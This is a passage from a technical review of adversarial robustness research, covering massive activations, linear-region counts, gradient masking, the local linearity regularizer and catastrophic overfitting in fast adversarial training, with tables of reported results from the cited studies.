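The conditions are strict, because even one neuron with no weight on the massive entry violates them. The distance is also measured in the hidden representation, not in pixels. A second theorem extends the result to a whole network with residual connections, but the massive entry must be in that network's input. No pixel is that large, so for images the theorem applies only from the layer where the massive activation emerges. It doesn't cover attention or normalization layers, which all the transformers in the experiments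 have.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting the largest activations to zero in three trained networks. They used ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer; GPT, a small model trained on Shakespeare; and Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Network | Set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
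|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | Nothing | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | Nothing | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | Nothing | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
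| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Removing massive activations raised local complexity in all three networks, which is good evidence that these activations keep boundaries away from the data. In a fully connected MNIST network, setting the dominant activation in the last layer's input to zero similarly raised the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice of that layer's input space from 3,083 to 4,558. Partly reducing the activation brought back some of the boundaries.

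The evidence that the extra boundaries reduce robustness is much weaker. Zeroing the largest activations also lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points in ViT Tiny and 37.5 in GPT. A network damaged in this way may have smaller score leads, which an attack can overturn more easily even if no region boundary moves. Consistency avoids counting wrong predictions as successful attacks, but it doesn't correct for smaller leads. Zeroing random activations isn't an adequate control either, because it barely affected accuracy. A more informative control would cause the same loss of accuracy without adding boundaries near the data.

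Another explanation is layer normalization, which divides each representation by its standard deviation. A massive activation makes the standard deviation large, which shrinks the effect of a perturbation to the other entries. Without the massive activation, the same perturbation has a larger effect on the next layer, so it can switch more neurons and change more predictions. Local complexity and vulnerability would then both rise, even if the extra boundaries did not themselves make the network more vulnerable.

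Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, which is more varied than PGD alone, although they left out its gradient-free attack for the language models. The perturbations for the training curves were very small: 0.03 on MNIST, 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 0.01 for GPT's embeddings and 0.001 for Pythia 160M's. They don't give the sizes for the suppression experiment. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel, 0.0025 is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image with 256 levels. It is also less than a twelfth of the 8/255 that Xiao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Robustness at this scale may not extend to the larger perturbations in most of the attack experiments described earlier.

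Massive activations, lower local complexity and robustness again appeared together in Pythia 1.4B, a larger model from the same family, but relatively early in training. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that they appeared early because the dataset was much larger, which would fit the earlier finding that delayed robustness appears sooner with more data.

Massive activations that persist through the network can't be the only cause of region migration. They rely on residual connections to carry them from layer to layer, and Fahradyan and colleagues found that they gradually faded in a fully connected network without these connections. Yet Humayun and colleagues observed both region migration and delayed robustness in fully connected networks without residual connections.

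## Do small regions help or hinder the search for adversarial perturbations?

Small linear regions hinder a gradient attack only if the network's slope changes sharply from one region to the next. The attack can then fail even when an adversarial example is nearby, which makes the network look more robust than it is. If neighbouring regions have similar slopes, the attack works about as well as it would in one large region.

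### Whether a perturbation exists and whether an attack finds it

The minimal adversarial perturbation depends only on the network, but an attack's success also depends on how it searches. PGD chooses each step using the gradient at the current point, and that gradient is exact only inside the current region.

Consider a classifier with two classes, and let m(x) be the correct class's score lead over the other class. Suppose the straight path from x to x + δ starts in region 0 and has a share λ_k of its length in region k, where the lead has gradient g_k. The lead then changes by

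m(x + δ) − m(x) = the sum over regions k of λ_k g_k·δ.

An attacker who uses only the gradient at x would expect a change of g₀·δ. The error in this estimate is the sum of λ_k (g_k − g₀)·δ, which depends on how much the gradients differ rather than on how many regions the path crosses. The error is small even across a thousand regions if their gradients are nearly equal, but it can be large after a single boundary close to x if the gradient changes sharply there.

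For example, suppose two networks each take a single input u and have a region boundary at u = 0.01. The data point is at u = 0, where both networks have a lead of 1.

| Network | Slope before the boundary | Slope beyond it | Minimal perturbation | One gradient step of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight bend | −9 | −10 | 0.101 | Succeeds |
| Sharp bend | +1 | −10 | 0.111 | Fails |

In the second network, the lead decreases to the left of the data point, so the attack moves to u = −0.2, where the lead is still 0.8. Taking many small steps from the same starting point doesn't help, but starting at random does, because 47.5% of the points between −0.2 and 0.2 lie beyond the boundary, and from there the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Ten random starts all miss with a probability of about 0.16%. Zhang and Wu similarly suggest that PGD with random restarts may be so effective because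 the added noise brings more linear regions into the search.

### How similar are the gradients of neighbouring regions?

Zhang and Wu checked this in the regions they had found within 0.2 of each test image. In each region, they picked a point x and computed g(x), the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores. They then compared it with the gradient at the test image x*:

ρ = g(x)·g(x*) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x*)‖).

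This cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The gradients of neighbouring regions were closely aligned. Batch normalization slightly reduced this alignment. It usually increased the number of regions, as did the lower learning rate. In the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, batch normalization had a smaller effect on the number of regions, and dropout also reduced the alignment. The paper plots these results but gives no values.

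An image can therefore have many small regions around it that hardly obstruct an attack. But the test covers only short distances. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Zhang and Wu moved at most 0.1 from each image, whereas an attack that changes every MNIST pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8. They also chose directions in which the class scores stay constant within the image's own region, whereas an attacker would choose directions that change them. The cosine also ignores length, so a gradient could become ten times as long without lowering ρ.

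The agreement may also be weaker in deeper networks. Zhang and Wu's networks had only three or four hidden layers. They cite work on "shattered gradients" by Balduzzi and colleagues (2017), who found that the agreement falls rapidly with depth until the gradients resemble white noise.

### Counting bends and measuring them

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether the number of regions along a path indicates how non-linear the network is there. They used 1,024 closed paths near CIFAR training images, each joining shifted copies of one image with straight segments. For each segment, they compared the network's output f with a function a that changes at a constant rate between the outputs at the two ends. The absolute deviation is the area between them,

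∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx.

In both one-input networks above, the path from 0 to 0.2 crosses one boundary. The deviation is about 0.00095 with the slight bend, and the sharp bend makes it 11 times as large, at 0.0105.

In trained networks, the number of regions was almost unrelated to the deviation. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 if the paths had the same order on both measures, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. Gamba and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels, which forces a network to fit a more complicated function. The deviation was higher than with correct labels on at least 99% of paths. The number of regions was higher on 78% to 100% of paths in a ResNet18, but on almost none in a VGG8.

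Gamba and colleagues found that widening a ResNet18 steadily increased its number of regions. Its deviation from linearity peaked at the width where the network could just fit its training data, then fell along with the test error. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but were closer to linear than some narrower ones, which shows that region counts are a poor measure of non-linearity. The study didn't run any attacks, so it doesn't show how region counts or deviation from linearity relate to adversarial examples.

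### Gradient masking

A network can resist an attack without being robust if its gradients poorly predict its behaviour a short distance away. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Zhang and Wu cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) for the point that low agreement between regions makes attacks harder.

Training against a weak attack can produce masking. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks using PGD with different numbers of steps. Networks trained with one or two steps had an ordinary accuracy of about 84%, but their accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%. Networks trained with four or more steps had an accuracy of about 46% under the same attack.

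They measured how far the classification error ℓ departs from a linear approximation within the permitted perturbations:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

For perturbations of up to 8/255, γ was around 10 in the networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 in the others. Training had made the first group non-linear enough to defeat the weak attack, but a stronger attack could still find adversarial examples.

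### Penalizing non-linearity

Qin and colleagues turned γ into a training penalty, the local linearity regularizer (LLR). It is based on the bound

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x),

which follows from adding and subtracting δ·∇ℓ(x) on the left. If both terms on the right are small, no permitted perturbation can raise the error much. The network is trained to minimize

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ_LLR·∇ℓ(x)|,

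where δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. A few gradient steps give an estimate of δ_LLR.

As well as making the network linear, LLR limits how much a perturbation can change the lead, because it keeps γ small. Cross-entropy is curved even where the class scores are affine, so γ is usually positive inside a single linear region. If a perturbation within one region lowers the lead from 1 to −1 in a two-class problem, the loss rises by 1.00, but the gradient at the starting point gives an estimate of only 0.54, so γ is at least 0.46. Qin and colleagues derive a similar result using an approximation to the loss. In their experiments, a network trained with the γ penalty alone and a two-step search kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps.

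Another comparison shows how masking can change which method looks best. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| LLR | 54.24% | 51.13% |

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy with two steps per image, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training with LLR took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, LLR had no advantage in robustness, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for an adversarially trained network.

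The LLR networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, so they had no strictly linear regions. Their robustness can't come from large linear regions, although a network that is nearly linear over a wide area behaves much like one that has them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack, δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)). It finds the best perturbation of ℓ∞ size up to ε if the gradient is constant over that range. Training on FGSM examples is much faster than training on PGD examples, but it can suddenly stop working, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

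Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through such a collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where η is random noise of up to ε in each input value. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Adversarial examples were still easy to find with several steps, but no longer with one.

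They found the same collapse in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters, where they could identify the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Most of its neurons were off for a clean image, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

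A simplified case shows why the alignment fell so low. Suppose a network has a single filter, applied at 100 non-overlapping positions with equal output weights. If *a* neurons are on before the noise, *b* are on after it, and *c* are on both times, the alignment is *c*/√(*ab*). If one neuron is on before the noise, and the same neuron plus 49 others are on afterwards, the alignment is 1/√50, or about 0.14. Here nearby region boundaries do matter, because crossing them changes almost the whole gradient.

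To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. The table gives accuracy under a strong PGD attack of the same size as in training, for networks trained without early stopping.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
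| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD with 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD with 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

A random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. With early stopping, reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same accuracy as with a random start.

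Using GradAlign without adversarial examples did not significantly improve robustness. This fits Lee and colleagues' point that a gradient can be stable and still large. It seems to conflict with the results of Benz and colleagues, who greatly increased robust accuracy by training networks to keep their gradients similar. Attack size may explain part of the difference. Benz and colleagues used perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 0.25 in their main comparisons, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.7.

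Other methods prevent the collapse without aligning gradients. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the error of the linear approximation at the FGSM point. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the class scores rather than the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then found they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the images.

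### Catastrophic overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still disagree about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the network forgetting features that several classes share. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular prediction. They write that a systematic explanation is still missing. One of their remedies suppresses unusually large weights, which would fit the oversized filter in the one-layer network.

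*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline. Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack every 50 batches. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. This change in gradients gave a short warning, which measurements taken once per pass through the data would miss. After the collapse under the ten-step attack, accuracy under a three-step attack was still 86%.

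Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and these averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving from the averaged to the collapsed weights removed 69% to 77% of robust accuracy but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so training does little to reverse the change. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. It also penalizes differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images.

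The table compares this method with others under AutoAttack, for perturbations of up to 8/255. ELLE is a 2024 method that penalizes local non-linearity. The figures for the other methods come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
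| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM does much better here than in the previous table because the benchmark keeps the most robust version of the network from each run, usually one saved before the collapse. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so some runs probably failed. On all three datasets, the methods that explicitly penalize non-linearity do worse than Pan's, which suggests local linearity is useful for fast training but not enough for the best results.

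Pan's reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, so the gains there come from the rest of the method. On CIFAR-10, it triggered in one of four runs. Four runs without a collapse are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

### Region size or change of slope?

The formula for the change in lead leads to a simple guarantee that includes both quantities. Let D be the largest value of ‖g_k − g₀‖ among the regions within a Euclidean distance ε of x. No perturbation of size up to ε changes the class if

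m(x) > ε(‖g₀‖ + D).

If every point within ε of the input lies in one region, D is zero and the condition reduces to the theorem of Croce and colleagues. Otherwise, region size matters only through its effect on which slopes occur within ε of the input.

For example, the two extra neurons in the 3-4-5 triangle left the data point (0.2, 1.5) in a strip with a boundary distance of 0.01, so the earlier theorem guarantees robustness only up to 0.01. But crossing either edge of the strip changes the gradient by just 0.001, and there are no other boundaries within 0.2. Since the lead is about 0.5 and the gradient's length is about 1, the new condition guarantees robustness up to 0.2. Computing D exactly for an image classifier would usually require checking too many regions. Estimates from random noise or a gradient search are practical, but they can miss the worst region, so they don't guarantee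 robustness.

The change in slope between regions predicts whether a gradient attack will find an adversarial example better than region size does. Regions of any size barely obstruct the search if their gradients are similar, and in catastrophic overfitting the gradients stop agreeing before the one-step attack fails or at the same time. The evidence on region size is less direct, because none of the studies of catastrophic overfitting measured inradii or boundary distances.

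The change of slope is also more informative than region size about whether an adversarial example exists, but existence also depends on the score lead and the steepness of the network, as the condition above shows. Pan's results for individual images support this. During the collapse, images with smaller score leads tended to lose their robustness first, and a separately trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.
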